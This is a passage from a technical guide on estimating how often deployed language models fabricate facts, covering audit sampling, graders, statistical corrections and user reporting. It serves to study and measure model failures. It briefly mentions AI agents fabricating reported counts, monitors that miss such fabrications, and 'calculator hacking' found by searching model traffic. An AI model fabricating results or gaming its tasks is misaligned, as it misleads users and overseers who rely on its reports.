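| 32,000 | 96 | 0.24% to 0.37% | 2,450 |

The largest audit would occupy about 15 full-time reviewers for a month. For many operators, the audit of 5,000 outputs will be a better choice, because it takes less than a sixth of the time and is still large enough to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 1%. Operators can save more hours by using a grader to select which answers experts should sample at a higher rate, provided they correct for the uneven sampling.

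None of these intervals accounts for reviewers' mistakes. Wrongly flagging 1 sound answer in 1,000 would raise the measured rate from 0.3% to 0.4%, while missing one fabrication in ten would lower it only to 0.27%. False alarms therefore distort the rate more, but they are also easier to remove. A second expert can recheck every flagged answer, and a sample of 32,000 would produce only about 130 of them. To learn how many fabrications the reviewers miss, the operator can slip answers with known fabrications into the sample and exclude them from the rate.

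### Two published audits

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors check notes that a language model had written from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 25 transcripts through 18 versions of the software and its instructions, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked each sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors also checked 49,590 transcript sentences for facts missing from the notes. If the doctors shared the work evenly, each made about 2,500 judgements.

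Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47% of the total. Of these, 84 could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The 191 include sentences that wrongly denied something or gave a wrong cause or context. Only 82 were classed as fabricated, which is 0.63% of all sentences.

If the sentences were independent, the interval around 1.47% would run from about 1.3% to 1.7%. But each transcript supplied about 520 sentences, so even a ρ of 0.01 would produce a design effect of about 6 and widen the interval to roughly 1% to 2%. The 1.47% is also an average across software versions that differed widely. One version, which broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while another produced nine from the same 25 transcripts. To know the risk from one product, a clinic would need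 the rate for that version on its own patients.

Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a London company, and the audit tested their own software. This is a reason to want an outside replication, though it doesn't make the count wrong. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates in this field range from 1.47% to 61.6%, and that only two of the 30 studies in a recent review tested their systems on data from outside institutions or populations.

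The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a broader audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The organisers told them to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, a sensible rule for any audit that takes weeks.

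The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, in 20%. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as a link to an article that did not support the claim. Gemini had the highest share of answers with any significant problem, 76%, but the lowest share with a significant problem of factual accuracy, 14%. The overall ranking could therefore mislead an operator that wants the assistant least likely to invent facts.

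The 45% and 20% rates apply to the questions tested, not to all news questions or all traffic. The organisers began with popular audience searches and kept the 30 questions that most of the broadcasters had covered. They did not select for difficulty, but they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Each question supplied about 90 answers, so with a ρ of 0.05, the 2,709 answers would predict performance on similar questions only about as precisely as 500 independent answers.

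The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every problem that the journalists had rated significant, but the EBU does not describe a similar check of all the answers the journalists had passed. This procedure removes false alarms more reliably than it finds missed errors, so the true rates may be higher than the published ones. Asgari and colleagues reduced the risk of missing errors by having two doctors read everything, which took about twice the work.

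The EBU's sample was large enough because the problems the EBU counted were common. A random sample of 2,709 answers from the hypothetical service would contain only about eight fabrications, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the fabrication rate would run from 0.13% to 0.58%. Human audits also go out of date quickly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters had collected the answers from models such as GPT-4o.

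### Stating what an audit could have missed

An audit can estimate the overall rate of fabrication well and still contain no example of a particular kind. The operator should therefore report how common an unknown kind would have to be for the audit to reveal it. Williams and colleagues did this calculation before searching ChatGPT traffic for kinds of misbehaviour they had not already listed.

They assumed that an investigator would recognise a new kind if the sample contained at least ten cases. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough to detect. To achieve this, they divided the 5% equally, so that each kind had at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of the ten cannot be larger than the sum of their separate chances, which is 5%. In symbols, for a sample of N turns,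 they looked for the lowest rate θ (theta) at which

Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

The left side is the chance of drawing fewer than ten cases. It falls to 0.5% when the sample contains 20 cases on average, so θ is about 20/N. With about 700,000 turns, θ is about 2.86 per 100,000 turns.

For the hypothetical service, that threshold is 286 answers a month, just below the 300 a month in the earlier example of invented drug doses. With a sample of 32,000, the threshold rises to about 62 per 100,000, or 6,250 answers a month. An audit that measures the overall rate to within 20% could therefore find fewer than ten cases of a kind that makes up a fifth of all fabrications.

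If a single case is enough, the average number of cases needs to be only 5.3 instead of 20. The audit of 32,000 answers would then very probably include at least one example of any kind of fabrication that affects more than about 1,700 answers a month. However, reviewers may dismiss a single strange answer as an oddity, and they are more likely to see a pattern in ten.

The calculation assumes that the search finds every kind of misbehaviour that appears often enough. Williams and colleagues used an automated search because people could not read 700,000 conversations, and it found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. As evidence that such a search works, they say it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. If a search detected only half of all cases and still needed ten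 detected cases to reveal a pattern, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

Even a large random audit will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million answers would occur about once a month in the invented service, and a sample of 700,000 would have only a 7% chance of including it. The threshold also applies only to traffic on the original list, so an audit that excluded conversations with attached files cannot rule out a fabrication that occurs mainly in those conversations.

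### Reviews that find failures but give no rate

Reviewers can look for new kinds of failure with less work if they don't try to measure a failure rate. The MATRI team does this every week. It filters the assistant's conversations, removes duplicates and sets aside greetings and acknowledgements. Reviewers then look for missed emergencies, unnecessary warnings, calculation errors and answers that ignore what the user said earlier. They record recurring patterns, collect examples and recommend changes to the system.

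Jha and colleagues say they designed this review to find failures, not to estimate how often failures occur. They do not describe random sampling, and they changed the procedure as they discovered new problems, so a rise in failures from one week to the next might only mean that reviewers had started looking for something else. They also do not treat the reviewers' risk labels as equivalent to a clinician's verdict.

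Removing duplicates saves reviewers from rereading the same exchange, but it would badly distort an estimate of the fabrication rate. Suppose 500 users of the hypothetical service ask the same question about a medicine and receive the same invented dose, while another 500 ask different questions and receive sound answers. After removing duplicates, reviewers would see one fabrication among 501 answers, or 0.2%, although half of the users had received one. They would still have found the invented dose, which a random audit of a few thousand answers would probably miss. The operator could then add it to the worked examples in its case definition and draw a random sample of answers about medicines, duplicates included, to measure how common such doses are.

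## Screening with an automatic grader and correcting for its errors

An automatic grader can check all 10 million answers the hypothetical service gives each month, but most of its flags will be false positives. The operator needs to know which fabrications the grader can detect, and needs experts to check some answers so that the grader's count can be corrected.

OpenAI's grader for fabricated facts read the model's written reasoning, which many operators cannot see. Other graders look up names in a register, compare an answer with a supplied document, search the web, or compare several answers to the same question.

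### Looking up names in a register

A register lookup works best when a single list shows whether something exists. Software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install by name, nearly meet this condition. PyPI, the main register for the programming language Python, lists more than 700,000 packages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Spracklen and colleagues in which 19.7% of the packages that 16 models recommended were invented or otherwise invalid. The paper's own method prevents the problem by stopping a model from writing an unlisted name in an installation command.

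A listed package can still be the wrong one. Models often repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can register one of them and fill the package with malicious code, and a lookup in the live register will then find it. The operator can check against a vetted copy of the register instead, but this will flag some genuine new packages. A lookup also passes a real package that has nothing to do with the user's task.

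References to research papers are harder to check, because no list of papers is complete and people write the same reference in many ways. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a typical tool, which uses a language model to split a reference into title, authors, venue and year. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, and scores how well each field matches the closest papers.

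In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, such as a wrong title, an untraceable paper or a wrong DOI (a paper's permanent identifier).

| Tool | Bad references flagged (sensitivity) | Sound references accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 35 of 71 (49%) |
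| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 37 of 71 (52%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 43 of 71 (61%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 51 of 71 (72%) |

The two tools that missed the fewest bad references wrongly flagged about half of the sound ones. The tools misread PDFs, searched databases with gaps, and mishandled incomplete records. The test was small, so the percentages are rough. RefChecker's measured sensitivity was 97%, for example, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 84%.

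For American case law, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) takes up to about 50 pages of text, extracts the citations and matches them against a database of nearly ten million. It does not check statutes, law journals or citations without a page number, according to the instructions in Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup*. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial of a product that uses this database. The product flagged the cases the reviewer had made up, but it also flagged real cases that were cited only by a number from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, or whose names the brief had abbreviated.

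A register can show that a cited case exists, but not that it supports the argument. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explain that looking up a citation there can identify nonexistent cases and citations whose name and number belong to different cases. The checker needs the text of the judgment to find a misquotation, a wrong page reference or a misrepresented ruling.

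### Comparing an answer with a supplied document

If the user supplied a document, the grader can check each claim against it. *FaithLens* (2025) counts a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim fails if the document contradicts it or doesn't contain it.

Automatic graders do well on news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 sentences from news summaries. Two people who independently labelled 269 sentences agreed on only 87% before they resolved their disagreements.

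Other material is harder to grade. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports graders' *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets. Two of the graders, Qwen3-32B and MiniCheck-7B, averaged about 77%, but their scores ranged from about 60% on one dataset to about 90% on another. A larger model is not always a better grader. According to *FaithLens*, a grader with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, outperformed GPT-5.2 on 12 tasks of this kind.

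Some of the grader's apparent mistakes are disagreements about the case definition. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. The operator should therefore give the grader and the reviewers the same definition and worked examples. Even then, checking claims against the document will not catch falsehoods that the document itself contains.

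### Searching the web with a language model

When there is no supplied document, a language model can look for evidence. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this on 1,300 legal excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 had errors. The researchers had planted most of the errors in real briefs and took the rest from case summaries that models had written. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, a combined measure of sensitivity and precision, was only 55.0%, which implies a precision of about 41%. Most of its flags were wrong even though a quarter of the citations were faulty. (A few of those flags may have been right, because the system also found genuine mistakes by the briefs' human authors.)

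GPT-5 did worst on wrong page references, catching 52.8%, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It also needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, so checking all of the invented service's traffic would take about 150 million steps a month.

Web search is least useful for obscure facts, which models are especially likely to invent. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, found no usable web evidence for 28.2% of the more obscure subjects. The grader needs the same "unverifiable" label as the human reviewers, because treating claims without evidence as fabricated will raise false flags and accepting them as true will miss fabrications.

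Newer models' labels for factual claims still differ from human labels more often than people's labels differ from each other. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two people with web access labelled 109 claims from English biographies and agreed on 88.1% of them. Labels from a GPT-5.6 model matched human labels 75.7% of the time.

### Comparing repeated answers

If a model is making up an answer, it may make up a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that needs no outside evidence. They asked a model the same question ten times and used a second model to group the answers by meaning. They then calculated how widely the answers were spread:

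semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The operator flags questions whose entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. In one example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

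Researchers usually score this method by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, though all the models are now old.

The method did much worse on a newer model. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tried it on GPT-5.4 with seven question datasets and got scores between 0.48 and 0.62. The main problem was consistent errors. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had repeated answers that all fell into one group, so their entropy was zero. Grouping answers by the similarity of their text may partly explain this, because two readings of a cheque that differ by one digit look almost identical.

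A model's answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial has several correct answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Semantic entropy therefore flags correct answers to ambiguous questions, and it also misses fabrications that the model repeats.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) helps show which fabrications the method misses. Two older models answered each question five times. When a fabrication had little connection with what the model had learned about the subject, a consistency check at a middle threshold had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 93%. When the model built a fabrication from real associations, such as by giving the city where someone worked as their birthplace, the figures fell to 60% and 68%.

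Other signals may work better. On GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues got scores of 0.56 to 0.81 by measuring how much the model's confidence in its wording varied between answers. This requires word probabilities from the vendor. For short factual answers, a crude comparison of the words in repeated answers may be enough. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), that comparison scored 0.84 and 0.87 on two small models, while semantic entropy scored 0.69 and 0.89. With only 200 questions per model, the differences could be due to chance. But any method that needs ten new answers to every question would require the invented service to generate 100 million more answers a month.

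### Why most flags are false

Suppose the invented service's grader has a sensitivity of 80%, slightly below GPT-5's on legal citations, and a specificity of 99%. The specificity is optimistic, since the reference checkers' was only 25% to 72%.

| | Fabrications | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24,000 | 99,700 | 123,700 |
| Not flagged | 6,000 | 9,870,300 | 9,876,300 |
| Total | 30,000 | 9,970,000 | 10,000,000 |

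Of the 123,700 answers the grader flags, 24,000 are fabrications, a precision of 19%. The grader flags 1.24% of all answers, about four times the true fabrication rate. Perfect sensitivity would raise the precision to only 23%. Raising the specificity to 99.9%, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise it to 71%.

The same grader would be much more useful where fabrications are common. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked GPT-5.1 to draft legal documents, 6.57% of its case citations were nonexistent or mismatched. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a precision of 85% on those citations.

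Where fabrications are rare, investigators can run several checks in sequence. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit, published by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, that covered 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, about one in 24,000. A single check that wrongly flagged one sound reference in 1,000 would have produced about 97,000 false flags. Topaz and colleagues instead compared each identifier with the reference's other details, searched for the title in several databases, filtered the remaining suspects automatically and confirmed cases by hand. Each extra step removes false flags but can also discard real fabrications, so a count made this way is more likely to be too low than too high.

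### Correcting the flagged share

If the operator knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work back from the flagged share to the true rate. The flagged share f includes fabrications that the grader caught and sound answers that it wrongly flagged. If the true fabrication rate is p,

f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

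f = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

and therefore

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model graders. For the invented service, it gives (0.01237 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00237 / 0.79 = 0.3%, the correct rate.

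The result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. The formula subtracts the expected number of false flags from the total flagged, and because most flags are false, a small error in that expected number greatly changes the remainder.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 98.7% | below zero |
| 98.8% | 0.05% |
| 99.0% | 0.30% |
| 99.2% | 0.55% |

An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 70% instead of 80% would change the estimate only from 0.30% to 0.34%.

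Researchers have run into this problem with real graders. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviews were similar. The model correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction sets the estimate to zero whenever the model flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. With only 94 pairs, the true specificity could be from about 91% to 99%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

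The same paper shows how an uncorrected rate can make a grader look more accurate than it is. Its grader made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these partly cancelled out, so the measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points. In the invented service, the 6,000 missed fabrications would offset only a small part of the 99,700 false flags.

Experts would need to check about 170,000 sound answers to measure the specificity accurately enough to estimate the fabrication rate within a fifth of its true value. A simple random audit needs 32,000 answers for the same margin and no grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction makes better use of human labels than a direct audit. The correction does best when about half of the outputs are positive and worst when positives are very rare or very common.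 By their formula, a grader with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above about 99.86% to match a direct audit of the invented service.

Even at less extreme rates, some graders are too inaccurate for the correction to improve on human labels alone. This was true of all seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

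### Checking samples of flagged and unflagged answers

The operator can avoid estimating the specificity at all. It uses the grader only to sort the month's answers into two groups, and experts then check a random sample from each. The estimate is

fabrications = flagged answers × share of fabrications in the flagged sample + unflagged answers × share of fabrications in the unflagged sample

Suppose experts check 1,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged answers from the invented service and find the expected number of fabrications in each.

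| Group | Answers in the month | Answers checked | Fabrications found | Answers each one stands for | Estimated fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 123,700 | 1,000 | 194 | 124 | 24,000 |
| Unflagged | 9,876,300 | 5,000 | 3 | 1,975 | 5,900 |

The total is about 29,900, or 0.30%. This method does not systematically overestimate or underestimate the rate, however bad the grader is, because the experts supply the labels in both groups. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise.

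The operator needs the unflagged sample because, if it checked only flagged answers, it would miss a fifth of the fabrications and have no way of knowing. But most of the uncertainty in the total comes from this sample, which contained only three fabrications. The exact interval around 3 in 5,000 corresponds to between 1,200 and 17,300 missed fabrications. Adding the 24,000 from the flagged group gives roughly 25,000 to 41,000. Another sample of this size would also have about a 5% chance of containing no fabrications, which would lower the estimate to 24,000.

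By the usual approximation, these 6,000 checks give a margin of about 25%, while a simple random audit would need about 21,000 checks. To get the best precision from a fixed number of checks, the operator should divide them in proportion to

group size × √(fabrication rate in the group × (1 − that rate))

This comes to about 49,000 for the flagged group and 243,000 for the unflagged group, so about one check in six should go to a flagged answer. The operator won't know the two rates beforehand, but it can estimate them from a small pilot or the previous month's data.

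For a margin of 20%, the operator would need about 9,100 checks, 1,500 of them on flagged answers. If flagged answers take ten minutes each and the others average 4.6 minutes, as in the earlier audit, the work would take about 840 hours instead of 2,450. Even a grader with 50% sensitivity would reduce the checks from 32,000 to about 19,000. If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, the operator can sort the answers into more than two groups and check more of those just below the threshold.

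Experts must not see the grader's verdicts, because seeing them pulls people towards agreement. The labelling form used for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdicts. The operator should shuffle the two samples together before giving them to the experts.

As in a simple random audit, a second expert should recheck every fabrication the first one finds. This matters most among the unflagged answers, where one mistaken verdict would add nearly 2,000 fabrications to the estimate.

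### Adding the grader's labels to a random audit

An operator that already has a simple random audit can use the grader to make it slightly more precise. The method is *prediction-powered inference*, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a refined version called PPI++:

estimate = fabrication rate in the audit + λ × (flagged share of all traffic − flagged share of the audit)

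Suppose experts audit 10,000 answers and find 30 fabrications, a rate of 0.30%. The grader flags 1.40% of the audited answers but only 1.24% of all traffic, so the audit sample probably has, by chance, a slightly higher rate of fabrication than all traffic. With the weight λ (lambda) set to 0.19, the corrected estimate is 0.30% + 0.19 × (1.24% − 1.40%), or 0.27%.

λ determines how much the grader's labels count. The original method sets it to 1, which would make this estimate worse because the grader's false flags would add more noise than its true flags remove. The operator would then need about 112,000 checks for a 20% margin. The best value here, about 0.19, reduces the number of checks from 32,000 to about 27,000, but sampling flagged answers more heavily reduces it far more.

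Both methods still need new labels each month. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the base rate has changed since the experts labelled their sample. If the hypothetical service's fabrication rate doubled to 0.6% and the operator combined the new flags with last month's audit, the calculation above would give only 0.31%.

If the grader's error rates had stayed the same, the Rogan-Gladen correction would correctly give 0.6%. But if the specificity had instead fallen from 99% to 98.8%, perhaps because users had started asking about new topics, the correction would give 0.55% even with no extra fabrications. The grader would flag about 147,000 answers in the first case and 144,000 in the second, so the operator would need new expert checks to tell them apart.

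### How graders perform on unplanned failures

Most of the accuracy figures above come from benchmarks, often with errors that researchers planted. Evidence on failures that arise naturally is thinner. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore, using conversations generated by a test program rather than real customers' orders. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic quality gate caught two. In another, reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the gate flagged none. When a grader flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

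The language model behind the system had flagged many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But it could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". Those scores had no effect on the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An operator can catch such a fault by feeding known fabrications through the whole system and checking whether an alert reaches somebody.

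The grader was moderately good at catching an invented statistic, which was visible in a single answer. It was worse at catching invented prices or items the customer had never ordered, because it had to compare the answer with the cart or earlier turns. Human reviewers missed problems too. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

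*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) tested monitors for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools. The monitors flag unusual behaviour, such as repeated actions or sudden changes in wording, instead of checking facts. In 30 runs without planted errors, the agents failed 11 times. Three of those failures were fabricated counts, and the monitors caught one of them.

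The monitors caught one of three fabrications, so their sensitivity could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. They also raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A random alarm with that rate would have a 74% chance of catching at least one of three fabrications. Dubey planned a follow-up with at least ten fabrications, but 55 further runs produced only two, so he drew no conclusion about detection.

Operators face the same shortage of examples. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, an operator needs about 61 known fabrications. In the invented service, experts would have to check about 20,000 random answers to find them. Planted fabrications take less work to collect, but they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

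Dubey got better results from a simple check that recomputed an agent's reported total from its tools' outputs. It caught all 26 fabrications in runs designed to provoke them. In a later set of 120 runs, it caught four of eight hallucinations and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 64 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 4.7%. The check works only when an answer should follow from records that the operator holds.

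A language-model grader did worse in the same study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, caught 54.8% of failures, many of them planted, and wrongly flagged 5.2% of runs without failures. If a grader had those error rates in the invented service, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

### Estimating still rarer behaviours

Sampling becomes impractical when a behaviour occurs once in a million answers or less. One alternative is *importance sampling*, in which researchers make the behaviour more common and then adjust the estimate to account for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful outputs more often. Suppose the altered model produces a harmful output in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and each of those outputs is 100,000 times less likely from the normal model. Each output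 then counts as 1/100,000 of a case, and the estimated rate is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

Importance sampling fails if researchers can't find any examples of the rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced a method for this case that splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the original inputs did. The estimates can be biased if the two parts are not independent, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies events with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

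*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts. The forecast depends on the test prompts resembling future traffic, so the paper suggests building the test set from past usage or a small trial.

These methods also need a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. The work on one-in-a-billion events counts a single specified token (a word or piece of a word), which is easy to recognise. An operator with access to the model's internals could adapt such methods to estimate how often the model will cite one particular nonexistent case. To estimate how often the model will invent any case, the operator would again need a grader. If one answer in a million contained a fabrication, even a grader with 99.99% specificity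 would produce about 100 false flags for every real fabrication.

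## What user reports and incident databases miss

Users of the invented service see all 10 million of its answers each month, and their checking costs the operator nothing. But they report only a small share of the fabrications they receive, and the ones they report are not typical. An operator that measured fabrication by counting complaints would get a rate that was far too low and could change even if the model did not.

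### From a fabrication to a report

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. He learned that no such policy existed when the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia later found the airline liable, as Bajaj (2026) recounts in *Evaluation Blindness*. Few fabrications are documented this way, because the user has to notice the fabrication, care enough to complain, find somewhere to send the complaint, and describe the problem well enough for somebody to confirm it.

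The passenger noticed because he tried to use the policy. Someone who had asked out of curiosity would probably never have found out. Users who do notice may not care, especially if the mistake is a song's release year and they already know the right one.

People who want to report a problem may also struggle to find the right channel. At a NIST workshop, one participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw, and said the answer was still unclear. Balendran and colleagues note that even doctors who spot an AI system's error may have no effective way to report it.

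Users also find it hard to describe the problem. A report of a drug reaction gives the dose, the batch number and the patient's other medicines. Balendran and colleagues want a report about a medical AI system to include its version, the events that led to the error and any other software involved. Few chatbot users know these details, but a report button can attach the conversation and the model version automatically. A screenshot on social media lacks this attached data, and the operator may be unable to find the original answer.

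Small losses at each step multiply. The shares below are assumptions for the invented service.

| Step | Share that gets through | Fabrications left |
|---|---|---|
| The service gives the answer | – | 30,000 |
| The user notices a problem | 50% | 15,000 |
| The user cares enough to complain | 20% | 3,000 |
| The user finds the channel and sends a report | 40% | 1,200 |
| An expert can confirm the fabrication from the report | 50% | 600 |

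The operator gets confirmed reports of 2% of the fabrications. If it moved the report button somewhere more prominent and twice as many users found it, confirmed reports would double to 1,200, even though the model and its fabrications had not changed.

Plausible fabrications are also less likely than obvious ones to end in a confirmed report. Suppose 3,000 of the month's fabrications are obvious, such as a court case dated in the future, and the other 27,000 are plausible. If an obvious fabrication is 1.8 times as likely as a plausible one to get through each of the four steps, it is about 11 times as likely to end in a confirmed report. The operator might then confirm 330 obvious fabrications (11%) and 270 plausible ones (1%). Obvious fabrications would be a tenth of the total but more than half of the confirmed reports. An operator that set its priorities by counting reports would therefore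 neglect the fabrications most likely to deceive people.

### How often users press feedback buttons

Published figures suggest that 2% may be too high. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, including thumbs up. The study included only developers who had made more than ten requests, so unfamiliarity with the tool doesn't explain the low figure. Nam and colleagues think the developers had little reason to interrupt their work to rate responses.

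At a rating rate of 0.6%, the hypothetical service would receive 60,000 ratings a month. If users were no more likely to rate a fabrication than any other answer, only 180 of those ratings would concern fabrications. The operator would have to find them among ratings that praised answers or complained about tone, slowness or refusals.

An older research chatbot got more feedback. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users marked 1.1% of the larger model's turns as nonsensical or incorrect. In later data from the same chatbot, reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave a thumbs down to 2.2% of its messages, and 31% of users gave some feedback. People who try a research demonstration may expect to judge it, and the chatbot probably made more obvious mistakes than current models do. The reports were also noisy. Paid reviewers disagreed with 21%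 of the dislikes they checked from users of the smaller model.

Even when a large share of users have clicked a feedback button at least once, they may rate very few answers. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 users and found that about 400 had given a thumbs up or down at least once, and about 152 had written a comment.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses rated conversations with Claude, warns that these may over-represent both very helpful and very bad exchanges. A user who believes a fabrication may find it very helpful, and could even give it a thumbs up.

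Nam and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage of ratings by having a language model judge the mood of each developer's next message. This produced a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the rating buttons did, and most of the signals were negative. The model's labels matched human ones in 75% of a sample. An operator could use this method to find annoyed users who never press a button, but not users who didn't notice an error. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

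### Under-reporting by professionals

Trained observers also leave most problems unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 to find out what share of drug reactions went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious reactions.

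The invented service's 98% is at the upper end of that range, which is reasonable because a patient with a rash knows about it, while a user may not notice a fabrication. The range is also too wide for an operator to estimate fabrications by multiplying its reports by a standard factor. With 82% under-reporting, 600 reports would imply about 3,300 fabrications, and with 98% they would imply 30,000.

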